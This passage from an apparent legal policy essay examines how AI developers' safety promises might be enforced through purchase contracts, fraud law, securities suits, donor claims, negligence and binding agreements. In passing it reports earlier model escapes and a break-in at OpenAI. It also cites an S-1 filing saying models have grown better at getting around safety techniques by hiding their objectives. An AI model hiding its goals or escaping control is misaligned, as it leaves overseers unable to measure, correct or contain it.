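Those facts suggest poor safety practice, but whether they breach the agreements is less clear. The duty to consider only the mission applies to the PBC's directors, and staff may have made these decisions without them. The attorneys general would want to know whether the directors heard about the earlier escapes and what they did next. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose this and to say whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

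OpenAI can point to evidence that the arrangement works. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had met no resistance when it used its powers, and that its requests for more information had delayed other releases. After the break-in, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation. In August, OpenAI announced new safeguards, an update to its Preparedness Framework and steps to slow its training in the meantime.

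But at the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the PBC "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain sees this as a worrying departure from the agreements, which give the nonprofit a central role in safety. Almost all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they are largely overseeing themselves.

Bonta has sued OpenAI over the break-in, but the caption of his complaint does not cite charity law. He may find it easier to prove that OpenAI's public statements were misleading than to prove what its directors were thinking.

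### How a purchase contract makes a promise binding

A government agency that buys an AI system can make a safety promise binding by putting it in the contract. The agency can write its own requirement or require the company to follow the safety framework the company has published. A contract that relies on the framework should name a dated version, because otherwise the company might be able to change its duties by rewriting the framework.

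Governments already put terms about AI in their contracts, though few concern catastrophic risk:

- **Federal contracts for language models.** Trump's Executive Order 14319, of July 2025, tells agencies to require that the models they buy be truthful and ideologically neutral. If an agency ends a contract because the company did not comply and failed to fix the problem in a reasonable time, the company must pay the cost of removing the model.
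- **California's technology contracts.** Vendors must tell the state in writing if they are supplying generative AI. The state can add special conditions or reject a bid whose risks it finds unacceptable, and can order a vendor to stop supplying AI that it did not disclose.
- **California's planned certifications.** In March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to develop certifications in which AI vendors would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights.

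An agency could model a safety clause on the federal order by replacing "ideologically neutral" with "tested by outside biologists before release" and keeping the same remedy.

If a company breaks a term, the agency can demand a fix, end the contract and claim the extra cost of buying a replacement. For a serious breach, the government can also debar the company, which usually shuts it out of new federal contracts for up to three years. Debarment could matter far more than a fine under SB 53 to a developer with large government customers. But an agency that depends on a model may be reluctant to give it up.

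Normally, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a county could not sue drug makers for overcharging its clinics in breach of their pricing agreements with the federal government, even though those agreements were meant to help such clinics. Campaigners who persuade an agency to adopt a safety clause would therefore still depend on the agency to enforce it. And if the clause covers only the version the agency buys, the company can treat its other customers differently.

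### False claims for payment

The main exception to the rule that only the parties can enforce a contract is the False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty that in 2025 ranged from about $14,000 to $29,000 per claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A private person, often an employee, can bring the case on the government's behalf and normally keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Some judges have questioned whether the Constitution allows such private suits.

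A bill to the government can be fraudulent even if everything it says is true. *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) concerned a teenager who died of a seizure after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic. Her parents learned that many of the clinic's staff lacked the required licences or supervision. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, using codes for particular services and types of staff. The Supreme Court unanimously held that such a bill can be fraudulent if it makes specific statements about what the company provided that are misleading because the company hid its failure to meet an important requirement.

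The Court also set a "demanding" test for materiality, or importance. The government cannot make a requirement material just by labelling it a condition of payment. If an agency keeps paying in full when it actually knows about the breach, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

Suppose a developer's contract requires it to follow its framework, and it bills the agency for a model that lacks a safeguard the framework requires. An invoice that says only "model access, October" might not be specific enough under *Escobar*. The government would have a better case if the contract made the company certify with each invoice that the model met the framework, because the certificate itself would be false. The government would also have to show that the missing safeguard mattered to the agency. That would be easier to show for a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses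 than for an office that uses the model to draft letters.

A cybersecurity case offers a close precedent. Brian Markus, a former cybersecurity manager at the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, alleged that the company had misled the government about meeting the security requirements in its contracts. Aerojet settled for $9 million in 2022 without anyone having to prove that a foreign spy had exploited a security weakness, and Markus received $2.61 million.

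Vague wording protects a company less under the False Claims Act than it might expect. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the test is what the company itself believed when it made the claim. A developer that thought it was breaking its framework could not defend itself with a more convenient reading that its lawyers found later. OpenAI called its framework "ambiguous" in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. In a False Claims Act case, its internal messages about what the wording meant would be important evidence.

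The price of the contract limits the damages. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1. Damages of three times the loss on a $1 contract would be almost nothing, leaving only the penalty for each claim.

### When the government wants fewer limits

A purchase contract helps safety only if the buyer wants the safeguards. In 2026, for example, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to remove some safeguards.

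Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work, but the contract still barred the department from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

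Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what happened next, based on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

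The government used two legal powers against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment. The judge noted that shortly before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act against the company, which would have meant treating it as essential to national security.

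On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk covered by a 2018 law on the security of government supplies. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

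In April, after the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation, MeriTalk reported that Anthropic could not have Defense Department contracts and that defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the department. Contractors could still use Claude in other work, and other agencies could keep buying it.

Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche defended the department by saying that control over the military belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". He has a point, because voters can remove a president but have no say over Amodei. But the dispute also shows that a developer is in a weak position when it promises the public not to allow certain uses. Anthropic kept its promise, and the government punished it with a measure Congress created to keep unsafe products out of government systems.

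The pressure also comes from outside the military. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for the federal government, proposed a standard clause that would let agencies use AI systems for any lawful government purpose. The clause would also bar the systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's discretionary policies.

A clause like that could also weaken state law, because SB 53 yields where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. Suppose a company commits in its framework that every version of its model will refuse to help design biological weapons, but a federal contract forbids such refusals in lawful defensive research. The company could not comply with both, so the contract would prevail for that version. If the contract only allowed the company to remove the refusals, there would probably be no strict conflict, because the company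 could keep them and comply with both. No court has ruled on this exception. California's attorney general might also have trouble checking whether a company qualifies for it, since some defence contracts are secret.

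## Can customers, investors, donors or campaigners sue?

Private parties can sue an AI developer over some broken promises, but usually only to recover money they have already lost. Hardly any can make a company keep a safety promise it made to the public. The best counterexample comes from the clothing industry, where unions persuaded more than 200 companies to sign a binding safety agreement and later took two of them to arbitration.

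### Customers with a contract

A customer, unlike the general public, has a contract with the developer. Suppose a bank buys access to a model, and the contract requires outside experts to test each new version for hacking abilities before the bank's staff use it. If the developer skips a test, the bank can sue for its losses and perhaps end the contract. It might also persuade a judge to order the test, though judges prefer to award money where that is an adequate remedy.

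Such a term is hard to get because developers mostly sell on standard terms that promise little about safety. In 2025, OpenAI's terms for American consumers offered its services "as is" and sent most disputes to individual arbitration. They also capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or the customer's payments over the previous 12 months, so a subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $240.

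In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot cap the damages a company owes for wilfully injuring someone. But a cap can still apply to a breach of contract that violates no other legal duty, and skipping a promised safety test may be such a breach.

Business contracts also commonly state that the written document is the whole agreement. A developer can then argue that its safety framework and its salespeople's assurances were never part of the contract. A bank or hospital with enough bargaining power can insist that the contract include them.

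### People who relied on a promise

Promissory estoppel lets a court enforce some promises even though whoever made them got nothing in return. In California, the promise must be clear, and the person suing must have relied on it reasonably and foreseeably and been harmed as a result.

In *Aceves v. U.S. Bank* (2011), Claudia Aceves had fallen behind on her mortgage and filed for bankruptcy. She alleged that the bank promised to negotiate new loan terms if she gave up a form of bankruptcy protection that might have saved her home. She gave it up, and the bank foreclosed without negotiating. A California appeal court let her claim go ahead.

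An AI researcher might make a similar argument about Anthropic's old promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz writes that the 2026 rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone who turned down a better-paid job to join Anthropic because of the pause promise could at least show lost pay.

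Anthropic would reply that relying on the promise was unreasonable. The old policy had an exception for competitors, and companies had been revising such policies since 2023. The argument is stronger against anyone who relies on the policy now, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes itself as a "voluntary framework" and was the fifth version in the first seven months of 2026.

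Even a successful claim might do little for safety. In *Kajima/Ray Wilson v. Los Angeles County Metropolitan Transportation Authority* (2000), a transport agency had promised a contract to the lowest responsible bidder but gave it to someone else. California's Supreme Court let the losing bidder recover the cost of preparing its bid but not the profit it would have made. By the same logic, the researcher might recover some lost salary, but Anthropic would still not have to pause.

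### Outsiders to someone else's contract

A contract between two parties sometimes gives a third party enforceable rights. California's courts ask whether the third party would benefit from the contract, whether providing that benefit was a motivating purpose of the contract, and whether letting the third party sue fits what the contracting parties reasonably expected.

*Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009) shows how hard this can be. Since 1992, Wal-Mart had required its foreign suppliers to follow a code of conduct on matters such as pay, working hours and safety. Workers at factories in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua sued Wal-Mart in California, alleging that their employers broke the code and that Wal-Mart knew its inspections were inadequate. They relied mainly on the code in Wal-Mart's supply contracts.

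The workers' best evidence was a sentence stating that Wal-Mart "will undertake" measures such as on-site inspections, but it appeared under the heading "Right of Inspection". The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect without taking on a duty to do so. Wal-Mart had made no promise to the workers. The suppliers had promised to follow the code, and, as the law firm Littler explains, the clause let Wal-Mart inspect and cancel the contract if a supplier broke the rules.

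The court also rejected the workers' claims that Wal-Mart was their joint employer, that it was negligent, and that it had unjustly profited from their work (LexPlug, *Doe v. Walmart Stores*).

AI developers use a similar arrangement. Their usage policies forbid customers from doing things such as writing malware with a model, and let the developer investigate and close accounts. Someone hurt by a customer who broke the policy may want to sue the developer for failing to enforce it. The developer would answer, as Wal-Mart did, that the customer made the promise and that the developer only reserved the power to act. The outcome could differ if the developer had a contract, for example with a hospital, that required it to monitor for certain attacks and gave the hospital's patients the right to sue if it did not.

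### Investors and the share prospectus

Investors can bring two main claims over false statements under securities law, which covers shares and similar investments. One applies to the registration statement, the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. The other applies much more widely but is harder to win.

| | Registration statement (Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933) | Ordinary securities fraud (SEC Rule 10b-5) |
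|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Those in the registration statement | Any connected with buying or selling securities, including interviews and posts |
| State of mind | The company can be liable for an honest mistake | The investor must show intent or recklessness |
| Reliance | Usually unnecessary to prove | Necessary, though courts often presume it for widely traded shares |
| Missing information | The company is liable for leaving out material facts that the rules require | The omission must make something the company said misleading |
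| Cause of the loss | The company must show that something else caused it | The investor must show that the false statement caused it |

Section 11 also makes directors and the banks that underwrite the sale liable unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care, which gives them their own reason to check safety claims before publication. The main limit is that investors must trace their shares to the registration statement in question, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). Tracing becomes difficult once other shares are on the market.

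Investors sometimes win the harder kind of claim. Law360's *Musk Wants 9th Circ. To Weigh Twitter Investor Trial Loss* reports that Elon Musk has appealed after losing a trial to Twitter shareholders who accused him of defrauding them.

A statement of opinion can also be misleading. A developer that writes "We believe our safeguards are adequate" in its registration statement could be liable under *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) if it did not believe this, or if it left out facts that undermined the opinion, such as a warning from its own testers that the safeguards had failed. A vague boast is much safer for the company because courts tend to treat it as puffery.

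### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) a week later. Barmann reported on 17 November that the company would sell its shares that Thursday (*Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*, 2026). Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it stands when it takes effect, so it also covers changes made after October.

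Anthropic's S-1 filing is unusually frank about danger. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic warns that its models may develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It also acknowledges that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline" as a result (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

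These warnings mostly protect Anthropic. An investor who has read that safety measures may fall behind cannot easily claim to have been misled when they do. But a company cannot describe a risk as hypothetical if it has already happened. Facebook told investors in early 2017 that someone might misuse its users' data, although it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let a fraud claim over that warning proceed. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in 2024 without a ruling. If Anthropic's safeguards were already inadequate for a particular model when its registration statement took effect, investors could make the same argument.

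Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. An employee's public statements could help investors prove a claim like this. The State of AI, a commentary site, noted that Anthropic would be in an awkward position if it understated the gravest risks, because Evan Hubinger, one of its alignment science leads, had described them publicly under his own name.

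Investors would find it hard to challenge a change to the safety policy made after the sale. They would have to show that the registration statement contained a false claim when it took effect, for example that Anthropic was following a procedure it had already dropped. An accurate description of the policy does not become false when the company changes the policy a year later. Anthropic could also argue that five versions of the policy in 2026 had given every investor fair warning that it might change again.

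Securities law can also expose a cautious company to lawsuits. Mowshowitz understood from the filing that Anthropic would not slow the pace of AI development on its own, but on 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. If a company planned such a delay while selling shares and hid the plan, investors could sue over the secrecy, even if the delay made everyone safer.

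Section 11 compensates investors for a fall in the share price. Suppose an investor pays $100 for a share and sells it for $70 after news that the company skipped its safety tests. The investor can claim up to $30, minus any part of the fall that the company proves had another cause. AI shares were already falling sharply when Barmann wrote, so a company could more easily attribute the fall to other causes. A Section 11 judgment also doesn't require the company to run the tests, and people who own no shares get nothing. Chakravorti (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else.

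### Shareholders who want the company to keep to its mission

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's for-profit arm. According to Anthropic's filing, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly so that humanity benefits in the long run.

Members of the public cannot sue over that duty, but shareholders with a large enough stake can. Delaware law requires them to own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. A group of wealthy campaigners could afford $2 million of shares in a listed developer. While OpenAI remains unlisted, they would need 2% of it, which would cost billions.

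Winning a case would be much harder than buying the shares. A director meets the balancing duty by making an informed, disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. A decision to skip a test to keep up with competitors would probably meet this standard. A decision to release a model without reading a report that the model could help someone build a biological weapon might not, because it would be uninformed.

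Shareholders will find it hard to replace the directors instead of suing. The founders will control 50.1% of the ordinary shareholder vote, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. According to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, Anthropic warns investors that it may be hard to replace directors and managers.

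### Donors and founders: Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in federal court. He alleged that they had persuaded him to support a charity that would develop AI for humanity's benefit and had then used the charity for private gain. His claims at first included fraud and breach of contract. The central claim at trial was breach of charitable trust, the allegation that OpenAI had misused money he gave for a particular charitable purpose.

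Donors usually have no right to enforce the terms of a gift unless they kept that right in writing. Musk had no formal agreement setting out conditions on his gifts to OpenAI, so he relied largely on emails and its founding documents. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring before trial and called it a "toss-up" whether those writings created a contract or trust.

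*Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reported in May that Musk had lost his $150 billion case. The jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding, so the case did not settle whether OpenAI's founders had made him an enforceable promise. Musk said he would appeal.

Clearer written terms can give a donor a stronger case. In 1961, Charles and Marie Robertson gave Princeton University $35 million to train graduate students for government careers, through a foundation with a written purpose and board seats for the family. Their children sued in 2002, alleging that Princeton had spent the money on other things. Princeton settled in 2008, agreeing to pay $40 million towards the family's legal costs and $50 million to a new foundation. A philanthropist funding a nonprofit AI laboratory could make the grant conditional on outside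 safety tests and keep the right to sue. But the largest developers now raise money from investors and customers, so they have little need to accept a donor's conditions.

### Injured people

A person injured by an AI system can sue the company for negligence even if they never read its safety promises. They must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. If the company broke its own safety policy, that mainly helps to show a lack of reasonable care, because the policy suggests that the company knew about the danger and considered a particular precaution practical.

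Courts treat such policies as evidence rather than law. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), which followed a fatal crash with a police car on an emergency call, California's Supreme Court held that jurors should hear about the police department's safety rules. The jurors could still decide for themselves whether an officer had driven reasonably, regardless of whether the officer had followed those rules. Virginia's courts, however, generally exclude a company's internal rules, partly because a company with rules stricter than the law could otherwise end up worse off than one with no rules. That worry is reasonable for AI too, since developers can respond to legal risk by promising less.

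The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, are using OpenAI's guidelines in this way. They allege that OpenAI once told its models to refuse conversations about self-harm, then replaced that instruction with one to keep the user talking. They also allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It says that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he broke its rules for users.

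A safety promise can also occasionally help create a duty of care. A company that takes on a task that protects other people and does it carelessly can be liable to someone who is harmed because they, or a person responsible for them, relied on the company to do it. A developer that told hospitals it would alert them to attacks on their systems, and then stopped monitoring for attacks, might owe a duty to patients. A general promise to monitor for misuse would be a much weaker basis for a claim, since few victims, or people responsible for them, would have acted differently because of it.

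The damages can be large, especially if a jury adds punitive damages for conscious disregard of safety. But the claim arises only after someone is hurt. If a developer releases a model without a promised filter and nobody uses it to make a weapon, there is no injured person to bring the case.

### Campaigners with a signed agreement

Campaigners usually have no contract with the company, own none of its shares and have suffered no injury. Apart from the claims nonprofits are testing under the Unfair Competition Law, their most promising option is to get the company to sign an agreement with them. The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh is a large-scale example.

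On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Many factories supplying Western clothing companies had passed inspections under those companies' voluntary codes of conduct. Within a month, dozens of companies had signed a five-year contract with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and their Bangladeshi affiliates. More than 200 companies eventually signed, covering about 1,600 factories. Four labour-rights groups signed as witnesses.

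The Accord gave the companies and unions specific jobs:

- Independent engineers inspected each factory and published what they found, with a deadline for every repair.
- The companies had to make their suppliers carry out the repairs and ensure that the suppliers could afford them, for example through loans or better prices.
- If a factory refused, the companies had to stop buying from it.
- The companies paid for the inspections according to how much they bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each.

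If a union thought a company had broken the agreement, it first took the complaint to a steering committee. The committee had equal numbers of company and union representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Either side could then go to binding arbitration. A court in the company's home country could enforce the award, helped by the New York Convention, a treaty under which most countries recognise foreign arbitration awards.

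The unions used this power in 2016 to bring cases against two global brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that the brands had neither made suppliers complete repairs on time nor helped make the repairs affordable. The brands objected that the cases were premature, but in September 2017 the arbitrators let both go ahead. One brand settled that December for an undisclosed sum. The other settled in January 2018 for $2.3 million, of which $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund for supply-chain workers.

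These sums are tiny for a global brand, and the arbitrators never ruled on whether either company had broken its promise. The arbitrators also agreed to keep the brands' names secret, so the unions could not use the cases to shame the companies. But most of the second settlement paid for the safety work the company had allegedly neglected, which investors' lawsuits rarely achieve. The Accord as a whole did much better than the codes before it. By early 2019, factories had fixed about 90% of the hazards found in the first inspections.

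The workers who sued Wal-Mart had tried to enforce a contract to which they were not parties. Workers' unions were parties to the Accord, so they did not need to persuade a judge that it was meant to benefit them. Wal-Mart and Gap refused to sign the Accord, and Gap objected to its legal liability. The two companies set up a rival programme that gave unions no comparable right to arbitration.

### Why the clothing companies signed, and whether AI companies would

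Before the disaster, the unions and campaigners had offered a similar agreement that needed four companies to take effect, but only PVH, the owner of Calvin Klein, and the German retailer Tchibo accepted. That changed after people found the labels of well-known brands in the rubble. More than a million people signed petitions, and the unions set a public deadline of 15 May. H&M, the largest buyer of clothes from Bangladesh, agreed to sign two days before it, and other large retailers quickly followed. Shoppers could easily shop elsewhere, and joining together meant that no company had to bear the cost while its competitors paid nothing.

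AI campaigners have less of this leverage. No AI accident has killed people on the scale of the Rana Plaza collapse, and the break-in at Hugging Face gave ordinary users little reason to leave ChatGPT. Safety work could also cause a developer to fall behind its competitors, whereas repairing a factory only made shirts slightly more expensive. A joint agreement would reduce that problem if all the leading developers signed, including those in China.

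Staff may have the most power. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Altman, whom it had just fired, and he returned within days. They were defending their chief executive, not a safety rule, and many own shares that might lose value if the company slowed down. Still, developers compete hard for researchers, and a group of researchers could demand an agreement with an outside body and a right to arbitration. Large business customers could demand the same when they renew their contracts.

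Campaigners who have already sued can also offer to drop the case, which would supply the consideration that a public pledge lacks. A developer worried about the nonprofits' suit to freeze frontier development might settle by agreeing to outside testing, with disputes going to an arbitrator. It would concede more if it thought it was likely to lose, so an early ruling that the nonprofits lack standing would leave them with little to bargain with.

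## Which wording makes a safety promise unenforceable?

Even when a law covers a safety promise and someone has the right to sue over it, the claim can fail because of the promise's wording. Some statements are puffery, too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. Others sound firm but contain an exception, or a word such as "appropriate", that leaves the company largely free to do as it likes.

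### Where courts draw the line on puffery

Most rulings on companies' statements about ethics and safety come from securities cases, in which investors or the SEC accuse a company of misleading the market.

| Case | Disputed words | What allegedly went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Singh v. Cigna* (2019) | "a responsibility to act with integrity in all we do" | The health insurer broke Medicare rules, and regulators barred it from enrolling new customers | Dismissed |
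| *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017) | "build trust in everything we do by living our values" | The chief executive broke HP's ethics code and resigned | Dismissed |
| Goldman Sachs litigation (2010–2023) | "extensive procedures and controls that are designed to identify and address conflicts of interest" | Goldman sold clients an investment that a hedge fund had helped to design and was betting against | Class action ended |
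| *Meyer v. JinkoSolar* (2014) | Environmental teams "on duty 24 hours" | The company's solar panel factory was polluting a river | Allowed to proceed |
| Signet Jewelers litigation (2018–2020) | Employment decisions based "solely" on merit | Managers demanded sexual favours in return for promotions | Allowed to proceed |
| *SEC v. SolarWinds* (2024) | A web page describing strong password rules and access controls | Staff used weak passwords and had far too much access | Allowed to proceed |

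The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided both the Cigna and JinkoSolar appeals. It called the statements in Cigna's code of ethics "textbook" puffery, as Simpson Thacher (2019) reports. It also rejected a claim over Cigna's annual reports, which said the company had policies for complying with the rules but stressed how numerous and complex those rules were. According to Dorsey & Whitney (2019), the court thought this framing "suggests caution (rather than confidence)". JinkoSolar gave much more detail, describing its pollution-control equipment and round-the-clock teams. A reader would conclude that the pollution controls mostly worked, but the company allegedly knew that they did not.

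In the Hewlett-Packard case, another appeals court worried that if every breach of an ethics code counted as securities fraud, companies would be liable merely for having a code. With SB 53, California's legislature openly chose roughly the result that court refused to impose on HP, by requiring AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. But a judge still cannot find a breach if a framework contains no commitment definite enough to break.

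A code of ethics can also contain definite statements. Signet's lawyers argued that, under the Cigna ruling, such codes were too general to support a claim. The judge held that Cigna had set no blanket rule, according to A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Denies Motion For Judgment On The Pleadings*. Signet later settled for $240 million. Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen note that some courts have since allowed claims even over boilerplate that lawyers would have expected to be safe.

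The case against SolarWinds, a software company, is probably the closest comparison for an AI developer because it concerned technical safeguards. Russian hackers had used the company's software to get into US government agencies. The judge dismissed the SEC's claims over blog posts and podcasts in which SolarWinds emphasised its "commitment to high security standards" (Cleary Gottlieb, *SDNY Court Dismisses Several SEC Claims Against SolarWinds and its CISO*). He let the claim over its web page continue because the page described particular controls. SolarWinds objected that it had written the page for customers, not investors, but the judge held that a false statement on a public website can mislead investors too (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds*, 2024). The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, before any trial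 on whether the page was false.

Goldman won on different grounds, after a trial judge refused in 2012 to dismiss the claim as puffery. To sue as a group, the investors relied on a presumption that false statements had affected the share price. In 2023 the Second Circuit ruled that Goldman had rebutted that presumption, because its statements were so much more generic than the news that made the shares fall (Cooley, 2023). That argument would not help an AI developer against the FTC or California's attorney general, because neither has to show that a statement moved a share price.

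Courts draw a similar distinction in consumer cases. In 2015, taxi companies in California sued Uber over its safety advertising. A federal judge treated the slogan "going the distance to put people first" as puffery, but let the companies challenge Uber's claims to offer "the safest ride on the road". Riders could take those claims to mean that Uber was measurably safer than a taxi.

By these standards, OpenAI's statement in its Frontier Governance Framework that "we build for safety at every step" is almost certainly puffing. An engineer could check the same document's claim that OpenAI encrypts the weights of unreleased models, so that claim is harder to dismiss as puffing.

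### How developers leave themselves room

A promise can be too specific to be puffery and still be almost impossible to break. These are the most common kinds of wording that have this effect, each with a current example. The first three examples come from the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's document for SB 53.

| Device | Example | What the company can say if someone alleges a breach |
|---|---|---|
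| Aspiration | OpenAI is "committed to safely developing and deploying" capable models | We were describing a goal |
| Discretion | OpenAI tailors its safeguards "as appropriate" | We judged that this safeguard was not appropriate here |
| Undefined threshold | OpenAI reduces risks "to acceptable levels" | We accepted this level of risk |
| Condition on rivals' conduct | OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor has weaker safeguards | A competitor went first |
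| Disclaimer | Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework" | We told everyone that it did not bind us |
| Right to amend | OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework "a living document" | We had changed the policy by then |

Such wording is common across the industry. Stelling and colleagues studied 12 companies' frameworks and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for decisions as important as pausing development. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many also promised to develop safeguards later without specifying them.

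Discretionary wording does not always give a company complete freedom. In California, every contract contains an implied duty of good faith, which usually stops a party from using its discretion dishonestly. If a developer's contract with a hospital required "appropriate" safeguards, the developer could not refuse to install any and simply announce that none was appropriate. SB 53 does not expressly impose such a duty, though the attorney general could argue that "appropriate" means what a competent developer would consider appropriate. OpenAI would reply that its framework describes its own judgement. Even if the attorney general won that argument, both sides would still need experts to argue over what a competent developer would have done.

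"Acceptable" is harder to define, because it depends on how much danger someone will tolerate as well as on technical evidence. Two experts could agree that a model has a one in 10,000 chance of helping to cause a catastrophe but disagree about whether to release it. Without a stated limit, the attorney general would mostly have to show that OpenAI's own staff had judged the risk unacceptable.

The effect of a disclaimer depends on which law applies. A disclaimer defeated the contract claim against Delta, but under deception law it may not correct a misleading headline. Under SB 53 it would have very little effect, because a company cannot opt out of a statute by calling its compliance document voluntary. Anthropic's label helps the company mainly because it has a separate document for complying with SB 53.

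### When a competitor lowers its standards

The condition about competitors dates from April 2025, when OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company says it would do this only if it:

1. rigorously confirmed that the risk landscape had changed
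2. publicly acknowledged the adjustment
3. judged that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
4. kept its safeguards more protective than the other developer's

OpenAI reasons that a safeguard achieves less once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If a competitor's model already explains how to make a particular pathogen to anyone who asks, a filter on ChatGPT might inconvenience biologists without stopping a terrorist. That may be true of one recipe, but the argument is weaker for a model with more users, better answers or a wider range of dangerous abilities, because each new source of help can still make an attack more likely.

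Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats from advanced AI. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could fall across the industry when several companies measure their risks against one another's. The fourth condition limits this for OpenAI, but only by requiring it to be more protective than its competitor, so even a poor filter would be enough if the competitor had none.

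The clause would make a prosecutor investigate a competitor as well as OpenAI. If OpenAI released a model rated High without safeguard X and said that a competitor had done the same first, the prosecutor would have to find out whether the competitor's system was as dangerous and what safeguards it had. The competitor may not want to cooperate. OpenAI also makes most of the necessary judgements itself.

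The public acknowledgement is the exception, since anyone can see whether OpenAI made one. If OpenAI relaxed its requirements in secret, it could not rely on the clause, and customers who had read the stricter requirements might have been misled. Deception law is the most likely way to challenge misuse of the clause, because the voluntary Preparedness Framework is probably not enforceable under SB 53.

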